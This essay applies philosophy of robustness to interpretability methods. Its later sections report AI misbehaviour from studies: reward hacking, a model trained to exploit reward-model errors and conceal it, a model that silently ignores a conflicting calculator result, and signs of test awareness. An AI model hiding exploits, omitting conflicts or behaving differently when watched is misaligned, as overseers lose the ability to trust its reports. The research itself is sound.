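Philosophers began arguing about the mesosome in 1993, when Nicolas Rasmussen presented it as a test that robustness had failed. According to Culp's *Defending Robustness* (1994), he argued that many techniques had supported the mesosome even though it was an artifact, and that microscopists had not used robustness to "decide reliably between conflicting observations". Rasmussen also saw an example of what the sociologist Harry Collins calls the experimenter's regress, because microscopists had to know whether mesosomes were real to tell which preparation was good, but needed a good preparation to find out. He added that microscopists counted agreement in favour of the mesosome and attributed disagreement to differences in the experimental set-up.

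Culp replies in *Defending Robustness* that a fuller reading of the research leads to the opposite conclusion. In the end, the more robust body of data did not support the mesosome, and microscopists were justified in using robustness to identify it as an artifact.

Robert Hudson rejects both accounts. In *Mesosomes* (1999), he argues that microbiologists used "reliable process reasoning", meaning that they decided which experimental process was most reliable and believed its results, without giving much weight to how many methods agreed.

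Rasmussen and Culp are partly talking about different dates. In 1965 the agreement favoured the mesosome and was misleading. By 1980 there was much more evidence from cells not fixed in the old way. Culp's account fits the later date, but it would have been little use to a microbiologist in 1965, who could have counted the methods carefully and still reached the wrong answer. Listing the steps the methods shared would have been more useful.

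Hudson's account fits freeze-fracture's eventual influence, but in 1967 the technique was new and experts disagreed about how to read its pictures. Its inventors thought a frozen membrane came away from the material on either side of it, while Daniel Branton thought the membrane split down the middle. Nanninga helped settle this by making replicas of both halves of the same broken bacterium. He printed photographs of the two sets at about ten square metres each, laid them on the library floor, and walked over them until he found two halves that matched. He also compared fractured cells with ordinary thin slices of the same material. So microbiologists had to establish that the process was reliable, and they did so partly by comparing pictures made in different ways.

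The regress was also less serious than Rasmussen suggested. Frozen yeast regrew, which is a reason to trust freezing that has nothing to do with mesosomes, and Nanninga could see what adding osmium did without first deciding whether mesosomes were real.

Rasmussen answered his critics in 2001 by attacking the practice of drawing general claims about science from its history. He has a point, since three philosophers drew three different lessons from the same episode. Still, the episode shows that agreement between different microscopes can mislead a whole field, and nobody in the dispute denies this.

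### Six tests of one extract

Agreement can also be weak evidence for something true. In the early twentieth century, bacteriologists knew that dead bacteria could change living ones. When researchers injected mice with live, harmless pneumococci, which form rough colonies, and heat-killed virulent ones, which form smooth colonies, the live bacteria became smooth and virulent. Some substance in the dead cells was transforming them, and it might be the material of heredity. Most people expected this substance to be a protein, because they knew proteins vary a great deal and thought DNA was a repetitive structural molecule.

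In 1944 Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty purified the transforming substance and concluded that it was DNA. Stegenga and Menon list six kinds of evidence for this conclusion. Four concerned the extract as a whole. Its proportions of carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen and phosphorus were close to those of DNA, and its absorption of ultraviolet light, movement in an electric field and molecular weight were characteristic of DNA. The other two came from testing whether enzymes could destroy its power to transform bacteria. Enzymes that break down proteins and RNA did not, but one that breaks down DNA did.

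Critics replied that the extract was probably impure. Chemical tests at the time could miss up to 5 per cent protein, so a milligram of "pure" DNA might contain 50 micrograms of protein, which might be causing the whole effect. Nucleic acid might have covered the protein and kept the enzymes from reaching it. All six tests used material purified in the same way, so a mistake in the purification could have undermined all of them. Stegenga and Menon call this a paradigm of pseudorobustness.

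The shared step did not weaken all six tests equally. A small amount of active protein would hardly change the results of the four tests on the whole extract, so those four add very little against the critics, however well they agree. The test with the DNA-destroying enzyme is harder for critics to explain. If a trace of protein was responsible, destroying the DNA around it should have left it active, and might even have exposed it. A critic has to suppose that the protein needed the DNA to work, or that the enzyme preparation also attacked protein. This one result is probably stronger evidence than the other five together, which people can overlook if they only count the kinds of evidence.

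Answering the objection required evidence that did not depend on the extract, and Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase provided some in 1952. They labelled the DNA and protein of viruses that infect bacteria with different radioactive elements, and found that mainly the DNA entered the cell.

### Thirteen ways to count molecules

Philosophers' favourite example of successful agreement is Jean Perrin's argument that molecules exist. In *Les Atomes* (1913), Perrin reviewed thirteen ways of finding Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a mole of a substance (for water, about 18 grams).

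One of them used grains of resin suspended in water. Like air on a mountain, the grains thin out with height. If they behave like very large molecules, then

n(h) / n(0) = exp(−N m g h / RT)

where n(h) is the number of grains at height h, m is the mass of a grain minus the mass of the water it displaces, g is the acceleration due to gravity, R is the gas constant and T is the temperature. In one series, the number of grains fell by about half every 30 micrometres. Perrin could measure everything in the equation except N, so he could solve for N.

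In another method, he measured how far grains wander in a time t. Einstein had shown that the average of the squared displacement in one direction should be

RTt / (3πηaN)

where η is the viscosity of the water and a is the radius of the grain. Both methods need the radius, but the mass in the first equation depends on its cube. If Perrin had consistently underestimated the radius by 4 per cent, the first estimate of N would have been about 13 per cent too high and the second only about 4 per cent too high. A shared step does less harm when an error in it would push the results apart.

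Radium provided a much more direct method. Physicists could count the particles that a sample gave off, measure how much helium the particles formed, and work out how many particles made up a mole. Ten of Perrin's thirteen results were:

| Phenomenon | Estimate of N, in units of 10²² |
|---|---|
| Viscosity of gases | 62 |
| Height of suspended grains | 68.3 |
| Displacement of grains | 68.8 |
| Rotation of grains | 65 |
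| Diffusion of grains | 69 |
| Cloudiness of a fluid near its critical point | 75 |
| Spectrum of radiation from hot bodies | 64 |
| Electric charge on tiny spheres in a gas | 68 |
| Helium produced by radium | 64 |
| Energy radiated by radium | 60 |

Perrin compared thirteen values of Avogadro's number obtained by different methods. All thirteen lay between 60 and 75 × 10²² per mole, and the modern value is 60.2 × 10²². Perrin concluded that the agreement gave the existence of molecules "a probability bordering on certainty".

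Each calculation assumes that molecules exist, so no single result proves that they do. But if there were no molecules, N would not be a count of anything, and it is hard to see why resin grains, hot bodies and radium should all yield nearly the same figure. The methods used different materials and equipment, and shared no extract or fixative that could have produced the match. They were not completely independent, however. The four estimates from moving grains lie between 65 and 69, closer to one another than to the modern value, so they probably share some error. An error of 10 or 15 per cent does not weaken the case for molecules, but it matters a great deal if the aim is to find their exact number.

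Castellani (2024), in *Convergence strategies for theory assessment*, describes philosophers' wide disagreement about Perrin's reasoning. Nancy Cartwright reads it as an inference to the most probable cause, and Wesley Salmon as an argument for a common cause. Others read it as an argument that the agreement would be a miracle if atoms did not exist. Hudson thinks Perrin was doing calibration, but this is hard to reconcile with Perrin's own statement, which appeals to the agreement between widely different phenomena. Historians also dispute how much the agreement helped persuade scientists at the time to accept atoms.

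Van Fraassen wrote about the case in 2009 and rejected the usual realist reading. On his account, Perrin showed how to measure quantities in the theory of molecules that had not been tied to experiment. This made the theory better by an empiricist's standards, and people could accept it without believing in molecules. His account fairly describes part of what Perrin did, but it doesn't explain why the measurements agreed. Van Fraassen would again decline to look for a reason.

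### When methods conflict

Perrin's case is also unusual. Stegenga (2009), in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, argues that different methods seldom agree, and that philosophers think otherwise because they read histories of success. Results can contradict each other. They can also be hard to compare, as when one group studies mice, another builds a mathematical model and a third looks at hospital records. Researchers then need further, possibly doubtful, assumptions to treat the results as evidence about one question.

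Stegenga's example is how influenza spreads. Many clinicians believed that it spreads only by contact, including by large droplets that travel a short way, because outbreaks did not scatter over long distances and nurses and doctors almost never caught it unless they had cared closely for a patient. Some virologists and occupational health experts thought that it could also travel through the air in fine particles. They cited mathematical models, 1960s experiments in which prisoners breathed in the virus through filters, and an outbreak on an aeroplane that had stood on the ground for several hours, where the seats of the people who fell ill suggested airborne spread. Officials had to decide whether health workers needed cheap surgical masks or expensive fitted ones. British guidance cited the "balance of evidence" but did not explain how anyone had weighed that evidence.

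In such cases, Stegenga says, robustness is "worse than useless", because having several kinds of evidence created the problem. The philosopher Allan Franklin had recommended gathering more evidence of different kinds until it converges. Stegenga answers that this may only add to the conflict.

Spencer Phillips Hey replied in *Robust and Discordant Evidence* (2015), which draws on clinical research, that robustness still has an important role in method when results conflict. Suppose, for example, that a drug helps patients in a small trial and does nothing in a large one. If the trials also differed in dose and in how ill the patients were, researchers can run another trial that changes only the dose. They can use the conflict to find the conditions under which the effect is robust. Nanninga did something like this when he added osmium to cells before freezing them. The conflicting results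 about the mesosome were more informative than the many agreeing results its defenders had.

The influenza evidence may also conflict less than it seems. The clinicians had good evidence that the virus rarely travels far, while the filter experiments tested whether fine particles can carry it. Fine particles could carry the virus and still rarely spread it far if people mostly breathe them in at close range. But this possibility helps researchers choose their next experiment more than it helps an official who has to buy masks this month. Stegenga is right that robustness gives the official no rule for combining the results.

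Hudson's rule is to follow the most reliable method. In a review of Hudson's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Stegenga imagines a drug that cuts the risk of death by 2 per cent in one small randomised trial but raises it by 1 per cent in ten large case-control studies. Case-control studies compare people who had some outcome with people who did not. Doctors often consider randomised trials more reliable, but it would be foolish to ignore the ten other studies.

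He is right about that case if the ten studies have different weaknesses. But if doctors tended to give the drug to sicker patients, all ten could be wrong together, as many pictures of fixed bacteria were. Someone has to find out what the ten studies have in common, because counting them or ranking them by reliability is not enough to settle this.

### Can one instrument be enough?

Sometimes no second instrument can confirm a result. Gandenberger, in *Producing a Robust Body of Data with a Single Technique*, describes the cathode-ray oscillograph, which Joseph Erlanger, Herbert Gasser and George Bishop first used to record nerve impulses in 1921. It showed small secondary peaks, or "wavelets", that probably nobody had described before. It also disagreed with an older instrument, the capillary electrometer, about how long an impulse takes to reach its peak. So the argument from coincidence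 could not support either result.

The older instruments had heavy moving parts, such as a column of mercury or a metal filament. Erlanger and his colleagues described all these recorders by the equation

M(d²y/dt²) + D(dy/dt) + Cy = f(t)

where f(t) is the applied force, y is how far the moving part has shifted, M is its mass, D is the damping and C is the strength of the force that pulls it back. In the oscillograph, the moving part is a beam of electrons in a near vacuum, so M and D are almost zero. The equation then reduces to Cy = f(t), and the trace follows the voltage faithfully.

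This relies on a theory of the instrument, but they had other reasons to trust the oscillograph. When they applied known steady voltages, the spot on the screen moved in proportion, at least between about −15 and +25 millivolts. They also needed to know that it could follow the quick voltage changes in a nerve. It recorded alternating current correctly, and its reading rose almost instantly when they switched on a steady voltage. A string galvanometer, which used the metal filament, took about six thousandths of a second to rise, too slow to follow impulses that peaked in less than one thousandth. The oscillograph also showed the shock used to stimulate the nerve as a sharp, separate spike, which the galvanometer blurred into the impulse.

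Other evidence came from the nerve itself. When they squeezed it, the peaks in the record disappeared in order. Nerves under pressure also lose function in order, movement before feeling. They then measured the diameters of the fibres under a microscope, assumed that thicker fibres conduct faster, and calculated a curve close to the recorded one. That assumption also helped explain the order in which the peaks disappeared.

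Gandenberger counts seven arguments and finds no notable assumption that all of them need. Only assumptions about fibre size and speed appear in more than one. He concludes that a single technique can produce robust data when several largely independent arguments support it. His analysis also fills a gap in Hudson's account by describing how researchers can find out which process is reliable. They had good reason to believe the oscillograph when it disagreed with the electrometer, because they knew why the electrometer's heavy column of mercury would distort a fast signal.

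But the alternating current, the sudden voltage, the stimulating shock and the equation support only the claim that the oscillograph records whatever voltage reaches it. They would not reveal a false signal caused by damage to the nerve, just as a perfect electron microscope would still have shown mesosomes in bacteria treated with osmium. Only the squeezing and the calculations from fibre size connect the record to the nerve itself.

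## Do probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit analyses rest on different principles?

A neural network is a computer program, so researchers can copy out any number it computes, exactly and as often as they like, without the stains or fixatives used in microscopy. But a large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, computes many thousands of unlabelled numbers for every word of text, and researchers need further programs to find patterns in them. A pattern found this way could belong to the network or be an artifact of the analysis.

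Probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit analyses are the main tools of interpretability, and researchers sometimes treat agreement between tools as evidence. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) describes matching results from several techniques as "converging evidence" from "multiple independent approaches". *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports checking a new tool with "independent methods". These are arguments from robustness, but neither paper bases them on Hacking or makes the comparison with his microscopes.

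### What there is to read

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each token a vector, or list of numbers. Each layer of the network computes something from the vectors and adds the result to them. After the last layer, a final step turns a token's vector into a score for every possible next token. The numbers the network computes along the way are its activations. Let h be the vector of activations at one layer for one token. In LLaMA3-8B, a mid-sized model from Meta, h contains 4,096 numbers.

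### Fitting a probe

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a labelled property from a network's activations. Someone who wants to know whether a network represents the language of a text could proceed as follows:

1. Collect some texts and label each one "French" or "not French".
2. Run the network on each text and copy h at a chosen layer and token.
3. Find a vector w and a number b that make w·h + b positive for the French texts and negative for the others.
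4. Try the result on texts that played no part in the fitting.

To compute w·h, we multiply each number in w by the matching number in h and add up the products. Suppose there are only two activations, and two French texts give (3, 1) and (4, 2) while two English texts give (1, 3) and (2, 4). With w = (1, −1) and b = 0, the French texts score 2 and the English texts score −2. The vector w defines a direction, and the probe measures how far each h lies along it.

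Probes take so little compute that they can run while a model is working. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by cheating instead of doing the task.

An accurate probe shows that something in the activations correlates with the label, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers can remove the component of h along w and see whether the network's output changes.

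### Training a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network, which researchers train to rebuild the first network's activations from a few active units out of a large dictionary. The encoder turns h into a list z of unit activities, often by a formula such as

z = max(0, Wh + c)

where W and c contain numbers that training adjusts, and the maximum sets negative entries to zero. The list z is usually much longer than h, but most of its entries are zero. The decoder then rebuilds h as

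ĥ = b + Dz

Each column of D is one unit's direction, so the decoder adds the directions of the active units, each scaled by its unit's activity.

Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give the usual loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. It is the average, over many activations, of

|h − ĥ|² + λΩ(z)

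The first term measures the decoder's error in reconstructing h. In the second, Ω(z) is usually the sum of the unit activities, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

If h = (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the decoder can rebuild h exactly from activities of 3 and 4 in the first two units, or from an activity of 5 in the third. The second term adds a penalty of 7λ for the first solution and 5λ for the second, so training favours the third unit. This preference comes from the researchers' expectation that a network represents only a few of its many features at any moment, not from h itself. If the network had two features that often occurred together, the penalty could cause them to be merged into one.

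After training, the units are numbered but unnamed, so a person or another language model reads the texts that activate a unit most strongly and writes a description. Lamsiyah and colleagues regard a few well-chosen examples as weak support for a description. The evidence is stronger if the description correctly predicts which new texts will activate the unit and which won't, including texts that nearly fit the description.

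The features an autoencoder finds also depend on how many units it has. Patrick Leask and colleagues trained autoencoders of different sizes on one model and found that about a third of the features in a larger one were missing from a smaller one. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, take this to show that an autoencoder does not recover the network's own features, and they add that without a unique dictionary the decomposition is arbitrary up to rotation. This second claim is too strong, because the sparsity term favours some dictionaries over rotated versions of them, though it doesn't determine which size is right.

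Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question whether any one size has to be right. They are responding to Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), who describe the field's hope in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* as "carving neural networks at their joints". Williams and colleagues reply that biologists study organisms, cells and molecules without asking which of these is the true division, and that different divisions of a network may serve different purposes. On this view, a difference between two dictionaries is less worrying, but a match between a probe and a dictionary unit is also weaker evidence, because a researcher who can choose among dictionaries can probably find one with a unit resembling the probe.

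### Tracing a circuit

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda) defines circuit analysis as finding the sparse subgraphs of a model that correspond to specific behaviours. A sparse subgraph contains a few of the network's parts and the connections between them.

Kevin Wang and colleagues looked for the circuit that GPT-2 Small, an early language model, uses to work out who receives something. Take the prompt "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to". The next word should be "Anna". The researchers' main technique was activation patching, which replaces some activations with those from another input to see whether the output changes:

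1. Run the network on this prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on a second prompt in which Anna gives the drink, so that the next word should be "Tom".
3. Run the second prompt again, but replace the activations of one part of the network with the saved ones.
4. Measure how far the answer moves from "Tom" towards "Anna".

Let L be the network's score for "Anna" minus its score for "Tom". The effect of the patch is

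(L after patching − L on the second prompt) / (L on the first prompt − L on the second prompt)

If L is 3 on the first prompt, −3 on the second and 0 after patching, the patch has an effect of one half. Researchers repeat this for many parts to find the ones that matter, then use further patches to learn how these parts affect one another.

The parts may be attention heads, the components of a transformer that move information between tokens. More recent graphs often use the units of a sparse autoencoder instead. Dunefsky and colleagues explain that this is hard because a unit typically combines a huge number of neurons, each with its own nonlinear response, so the graph easily becomes too large to handle. They use transcoders, which resemble autoencoders but learn to reproduce a component's output from its input.

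To change a unit's activity from z to z′ without other damage, researchers can replace h with

h + D(z′ − z)

This keeps the part of h that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. If researchers inserted only the decoder's output, they would mistake damage from poor reconstruction for an effect of the unit.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. To study this, they used an attribution graph, which estimates each unit's effect from how fast the output would change if the unit's activity changed slightly. In the graph, a unit for numbers ending in 91, active before the tool ran, influenced the answer more than a unit for numbers ending in 92.

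Patching involves a real intervention, but it can still mislead. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues found a way for this to happen, and two activations are enough to show it. Suppose the first activation is 1 when the answer is "Anna" and −1 when it is "Tom", but nothing later in the network depends on it. The second is always 0 in normal use, though the answer would change if it were not. The two prompts then give (1, 0) and (−1, 0). A researcher patches only along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2:

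(−1, 0) + [((1, 0) − (−1, 0))·v]v = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second activation is now 1, so the answer changes. The patch produced this change through a route that the network used in neither of the original runs, so the researcher could mistakenly conclude that the patched direction normally carries the answer. Osmium tetroxide misled microscopists in a similar way, by creating the structures in bacteria that it seemed to reveal.

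### Assumptions, listed and unlisted

Lin and Liu argue that researchers who make causal claims about networks should state the assumptions behind them, as economists do. Activation patching assumes, among other things, that the chosen parts account for every route to the behaviour and that patching doesn't switch on a dormant one. A sparse autoencoder's features support causal claims only if the dictionary matches the network's own features, the features don't break down into simpler ones, each unit stands for one coherent concept, and the dictionary leaves out nothing important. When researchers remove the direction a probe has found, they assume that the property sits in a small part of the activations and that they have removed all of it.

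Measures of a method's success usually don't test these assumptions. Patching can have a large effect by activating a pathway the network doesn't normally use. If raising a unit's activity changes the output, the unit can affect behaviour, but the network's own features may not divide up in the same way. If removing a probe's direction has no effect, the network may hold the same information elsewhere.

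Lin and Liu examined ten papers and found none with a section listing such assumptions. Eight of the ten offered a measure of success partly or wholly in place of such a list. Two coders also found no such section in a larger set of thirty papers, but they read only titles, abstracts and basic details, so they were very unlikely to find one. The ten-paper audit is therefore better evidence on this point, although Lin and Liu chose its papers deliberately and only one person coded them.

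Because Lin and Liu list the assumptions method by method, the ones that several methods share don't stand out. They are easier to see side by side:

| | Probe | Sparse autoencoder | Circuit analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | One layer, at chosen tokens | Usually one layer, at many tokens | Several layers, plus the network's output |
| Example texts | Labelled texts for one property | A large, general collection | Contrasting prompts for one behaviour |
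| Features are directions | Yes, if the probe is linear | Yes | Only if researchers patch directions or autoencoder units |
| Source of labels | People or a program, before training | People or a language model, after training | The people who write the prompts, and any labels on the units |
| Intervention | Only in a follow-up test | Only in a follow-up test | Yes, in patching |
| Use of another method's output | Sometimes autoencoder units | None | Often autoencoder units |

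Of the three methods, linear probes and sparse autoencoders have the most in common. Both may take the same vectors as input, and both treat a feature as a direction. Some researchers fit a probe to an autoencoder's units instead of the original activations. Such a probe cannot check the autoencoder, because it depends on the autoencoder's output.

A circuit analysis that uses a sparse autoencoder's units as the nodes of its graph relies on that autoencoder's dictionary. If the dictionary has merged two features, every path through the merged unit will have the same fault. Patching whole attention heads avoids this and needs no assumption about directions, but as with probes, a researcher must decide beforehand which property to look for and supply examples that differ in that property.

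A graph of single neurons would also avoid the learned dictionary. The forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises Goodfire's case that neurons are easier to interpret than people had assumed. In one kind of model, removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations raised the prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. The graph would still share the assumption that features are directions, because each neuron is a direction along one axis of the activations.

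### Two instruments or one photograph?

A probe and a sparse autoencoder arguably differ in a way that matters. The probe's direction depends on labels that the autoencoder never receives, so a labelling mistake can't by itself explain why their directions match. Luck is also a poor explanation. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 when they are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two randomly chosen directions will nearly always have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a cosine of 0.8 would be a far more striking coincidence than two matching dots.

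Patching adds a different kind of evidence. If a network uses a certain direction to represent French, we should be able to read the language from that direction, and changing the activations along it should affect the output. The second result doesn't follow from the first, because a probe can find information that the rest of the network never uses. Together, the two results resemble Stegenga and Menon's ideal case of separate evidence for two consequences of one hypothesis. Patching also resembles Hacking's microinjection, because the researcher causes the change.

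But a fault in the texts could still lead all three methods to the same error. Suppose that all the French texts in a collection are recipes and none of the English ones are. A probe trained on the labels "French" and "not French" may find a direction for cooking. An autoencoder trained on the same collection may have one unit that responds to both French and cooking, because separating them would not lower its loss. Someone who sees that this unit is most active on French recipes could easily label it "French". Patching activations from a French recipe into a run on an English news report may then make French words more likely. These results would all agree, but the conclusion that the direction represents French could still be wrong.

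Williams and colleagues borrow from philosophy the distinction between a representation's vehicle and its content. The vehicle is the thing inside the system that carries information, such as a direction in the activations, and the content is what the vehicle represents. In the recipe example, the agreement is good evidence that the researchers have found one real vehicle, but poor evidence that its content is "French".

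The remedy is to test the same probe on French news and English recipes. This would tell us more than applying another method to the old texts, just as Nanninga learned more by changing how he prepared his bacteria than he would have by changing the microscope. Autoencoders are usually trained on large and varied collections of text, so such a crude confusion is unlikely to affect them in practice. Subtler confusions are harder to rule out, such as those that arise when nearly all the texts about a rare topic come from one website.

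Sharing the activations themselves is less worrying. A fixative shared by two microscopes may damage the cell, but copying activations out of a computer doesn't change them. Stegenga and Menon's point about wave optics, that a shared step does little harm when it has no real chance of going wrong, applies here. However, researchers choose which layer to copy from, and a feature that is easy to find in one layer may be absent from another.

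By Hacking's standard, using a linear probe and a sparse autoencoder on the same layer is more like processing one photograph in two ways than like using two microscopes. Comparing their results can reveal processing mistakes, just as a second program might have restored the moon that engineers removed from their pictures of Mars. Patching whole parts of the network is closer to using a second instrument. A circuit analysis built on autoencoder units is an intermediate case, because it tests whether the units affect the output but assumes the autoencoder's division into units.

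### Does the architecture make linearity safe?

If features really are directions, it does little harm for methods to share that assumption. Saurez and colleagues argue that the design of a transformer forces at least some features to be directions. Several of its steps are linear, meaning that they only multiply activations by fixed numbers and add up the results. These include the step that scores the next token and the part of an attention head that determines what information the head passes from one token to another.

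Suppose one of these steps extracts a property, such as whether a text concerns France. Its value is then w·h for some fixed w. If two texts with activations h₁ and h₂ have the same value, then

w·h₁ = w·h₂, and so w·(h₁ − h₂) = 0

The two vectors can differ at right angles to w, but they must match along w. The linear step therefore gets its information about the property from the same direction for every text. A linear probe can find that direction too, and an autoencoder might.

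This is correct, but it follows largely from the definition. Saurez and colleagues prove the result for "communicable" features, and their definition requires, among other things, that a linear step can recover the feature. They don't prove that every property a network uses is communicable. Transformers also contain nonlinear steps, such as the one that determines which earlier tokens an attention head draws on, and Saurez and colleagues accept that features which act through these steps may be exceptions.

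Even very simple properties can fail to be directions. Suppose two activations are each either 1 or −1, and a property holds when they are equal. It holds for (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but not for (1, −1) and (−1, 1). For any w, the scores in each pair add up to zero because one vector is the negative of the other. A threshold separating the pairs would therefore have to be negative to lie below both scores in the first pair and positive to lie above both scores in the second. This is impossible, so no linear probe can read the property, although a nonlinear step could compute it easily. A sparse autoencoder might still have one unit for each of the two cases in which the property holds.

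Saurez and colleagues also trained a small transformer to do division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap round at 97 as hours on a clock do at 12. They replaced the usual linear final step with a small nonlinear network. The model answered about 95 per cent of new problems correctly, but a linear probe on the same activations got only about 20 per cent right. In some training runs, the model instead arranged the numbers in a circle, and the probe succeeded.

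They see this as support for their view, since the activations could take a nonlinear form once the final step no longer had to be linear. That seems right, but the result also counts against relying on probes, because it shows that a transformer can solve a problem using activations from which a linear probe recovers rather little. An ordinary transformer has a linear final step but many nonlinear ones before it, so a linear probe could also miss a feature that matters only to those earlier steps.

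The "converging evidence" in the same paper comes from three ways of classifying sentences that hint at something without naming it. One directly uses the activations for each class's name, another adjusts them first, and the third passes them through a sparse autoencoder. For sentences about kinds of animals in LLaMA3-8B, the three methods were right 84, 94 and 92 per cent of the time, respectively. For emotions, the figures were 52, 54 and 38 per cent.

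All three methods end with the same calculation, which measures how far a sentence's activations lie along the direction given by the class name. If that were a bad way to represent a class, all three would do badly. Their success is good evidence that the calculation works for many of these classes, but their agreement adds less evidence than it would if the methods were independent. Each figure also comes from whichever of LLaMA3-8B's 1,024 attention heads did best for that method, which inflates all three figures.

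The argument from architecture therefore justifies the shared assumption for any property that a linear step extracts, including whatever directly determines the next token. The assumption may not hold for properties that only nonlinear steps use. The argument also doesn't identify which direction belongs to which property, so the recipe problem remains even where features are directions.

### Tools that turn activations into text

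A probe produces a score and an autoencoder produces numbered units, but some newer tools produce text. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that these tools are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on deployed models, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built one called a natural language autoencoder, which consists of two language models. The first takes an activation vector in place of a word and writes a short description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training makes the average of

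|h − ĥ|²

as small as possible, where ĥ is the rebuilt vector. The team scores the result on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. The tools they tested reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

The loss does not require descriptions to be true, or even readable. Both models begin as copies of the model under study, and at first the copy that writes descriptions produces nonsense. The team therefore started by training both copies on summaries of texts. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries and was told to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" where the text ended. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that these instructions are leading. This first stage alone brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and the style of the summaries persisted through the rest of the training.

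Unlike a probe or a sparse autoencoder, the tool uses a whole language model to interpret the vector, so it could in principle pick up information that isn't stored as a direction. It also makes different mistakes. Given a passage about a historical dynasty, it may name a king the passage never mentions, and the rate of such false claims stayed roughly flat during training. A linear tool is much less able to invent details. Agreement between the two kinds of tool is therefore stronger evidence than agreement between two linear ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an autoencoder's units generally supported the tool's descriptions, although the comparison was imprecise because the descriptions were more specific than the units.

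Researchers can also use the tool to intervene by editing a description, rebuilding one vector from the original and another from the edited version, and adding the difference to the network's activations. The team gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet ending in "grab it", and the description at the end of the line suggested that the next line would rhyme with "rabbit". When they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and altered the activations to match, the model's line switched to "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

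Some tools that produce words still rely on the linear assumption. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which lists concepts that a model is ready to put into words. It averages, over many places in many texts, how small changes in the activations would affect later activations. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version and note that it is still a single linear map at each layer. The lens and a linear probe could therefore agree while both miss the same nonlinear feature.

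The natural language autoencoder has a weakness that no microscope has, because it begins as a copy of the model it studies. This matters for one of the team's main results. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had trained on invented documents about errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Those researchers had also trained the model to exploit the errors and hide that it was doing so. An AI auditor with the natural language autoencoder sometimes discovered this without access to the training data. An auditor with a sparse autoencoder found units for single habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

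The team had started the tool from the altered model, so its weights already held traces of the invented documents. A description that mentioned reward models could have drawn on the vector or on those weights. The weights alone don't fully explain it, because descriptions from a tool trained on a later layer did not mention reward models. Earlier researchers had also found no autoencoder feature for reward models in the later layers. The source hardly matters for catching a badly behaved model, but it matters a great deal for working out what a particular activation represents.

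### Evidence from behaviour alone

A researcher can also ignore the activations and study how a model's outputs change with its inputs. This method needs no dictionary and assumes nothing about directions, so by ontic standards it differs more from a probe than a sparse autoencoder does. Its weakness is that many internal processes can produce the same behaviour. Williams and colleagues still think interpretability researchers use it too little, because how a system fails can reveal which process is at work.

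An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a prompt written in English. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still replied in Russian. Schupbach thinks a new test should rule out a rival explanation, and this one ruled out the most obvious, that the word "vodka" had caused the Russian reply.

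The researchers suspected a mistake in the training data, and later found examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in its original language. This discovery is probably the closest thing in the study to Skaer's second microscope, because a fault in reading activations could not have put those examples in the data. It supports the explanation of why the model switched languages, but it doesn't confirm each of the tool's descriptions that led the researchers there.

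Behaviour is harder to use as a check on what a model represents but does not say. To find out whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being tested, the team took fifty tokens from each transcript and looked for descriptions that mentioned a test. They found them in 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, but in more than 5 per cent of transcripts for 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model's own text never mentioned a test. When the team made the prompts for eleven evaluations more realistic, such descriptions became rarer or stayed as common as before.

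These changes went the way the team had predicted, but an exam question also looks different from an ordinary request, and the descriptions may reflect that difference without the model having drawn any conclusion from it. When the team added a direction associated with testing to the activations, the descriptions mentioned tests more often. This result is useful, but it partly tests whether the tool can detect what the researchers had just added. In an evaluation about blackmail, the model's own text referred more often to being tested than the descriptions did, possibly because fifty tokens are a small sample of a long reply.

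Asking a model about its own state is another possible check. Shiller's *LLM Introspection* (2026) reviews a year of experiments on whether models can detect concepts that researchers inserted into their activations. He calls the results "fairly messy" and thinks other factors explain much of the apparent introspection. Written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable check. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and worries that it will become harder to catch problems by reading what models write.

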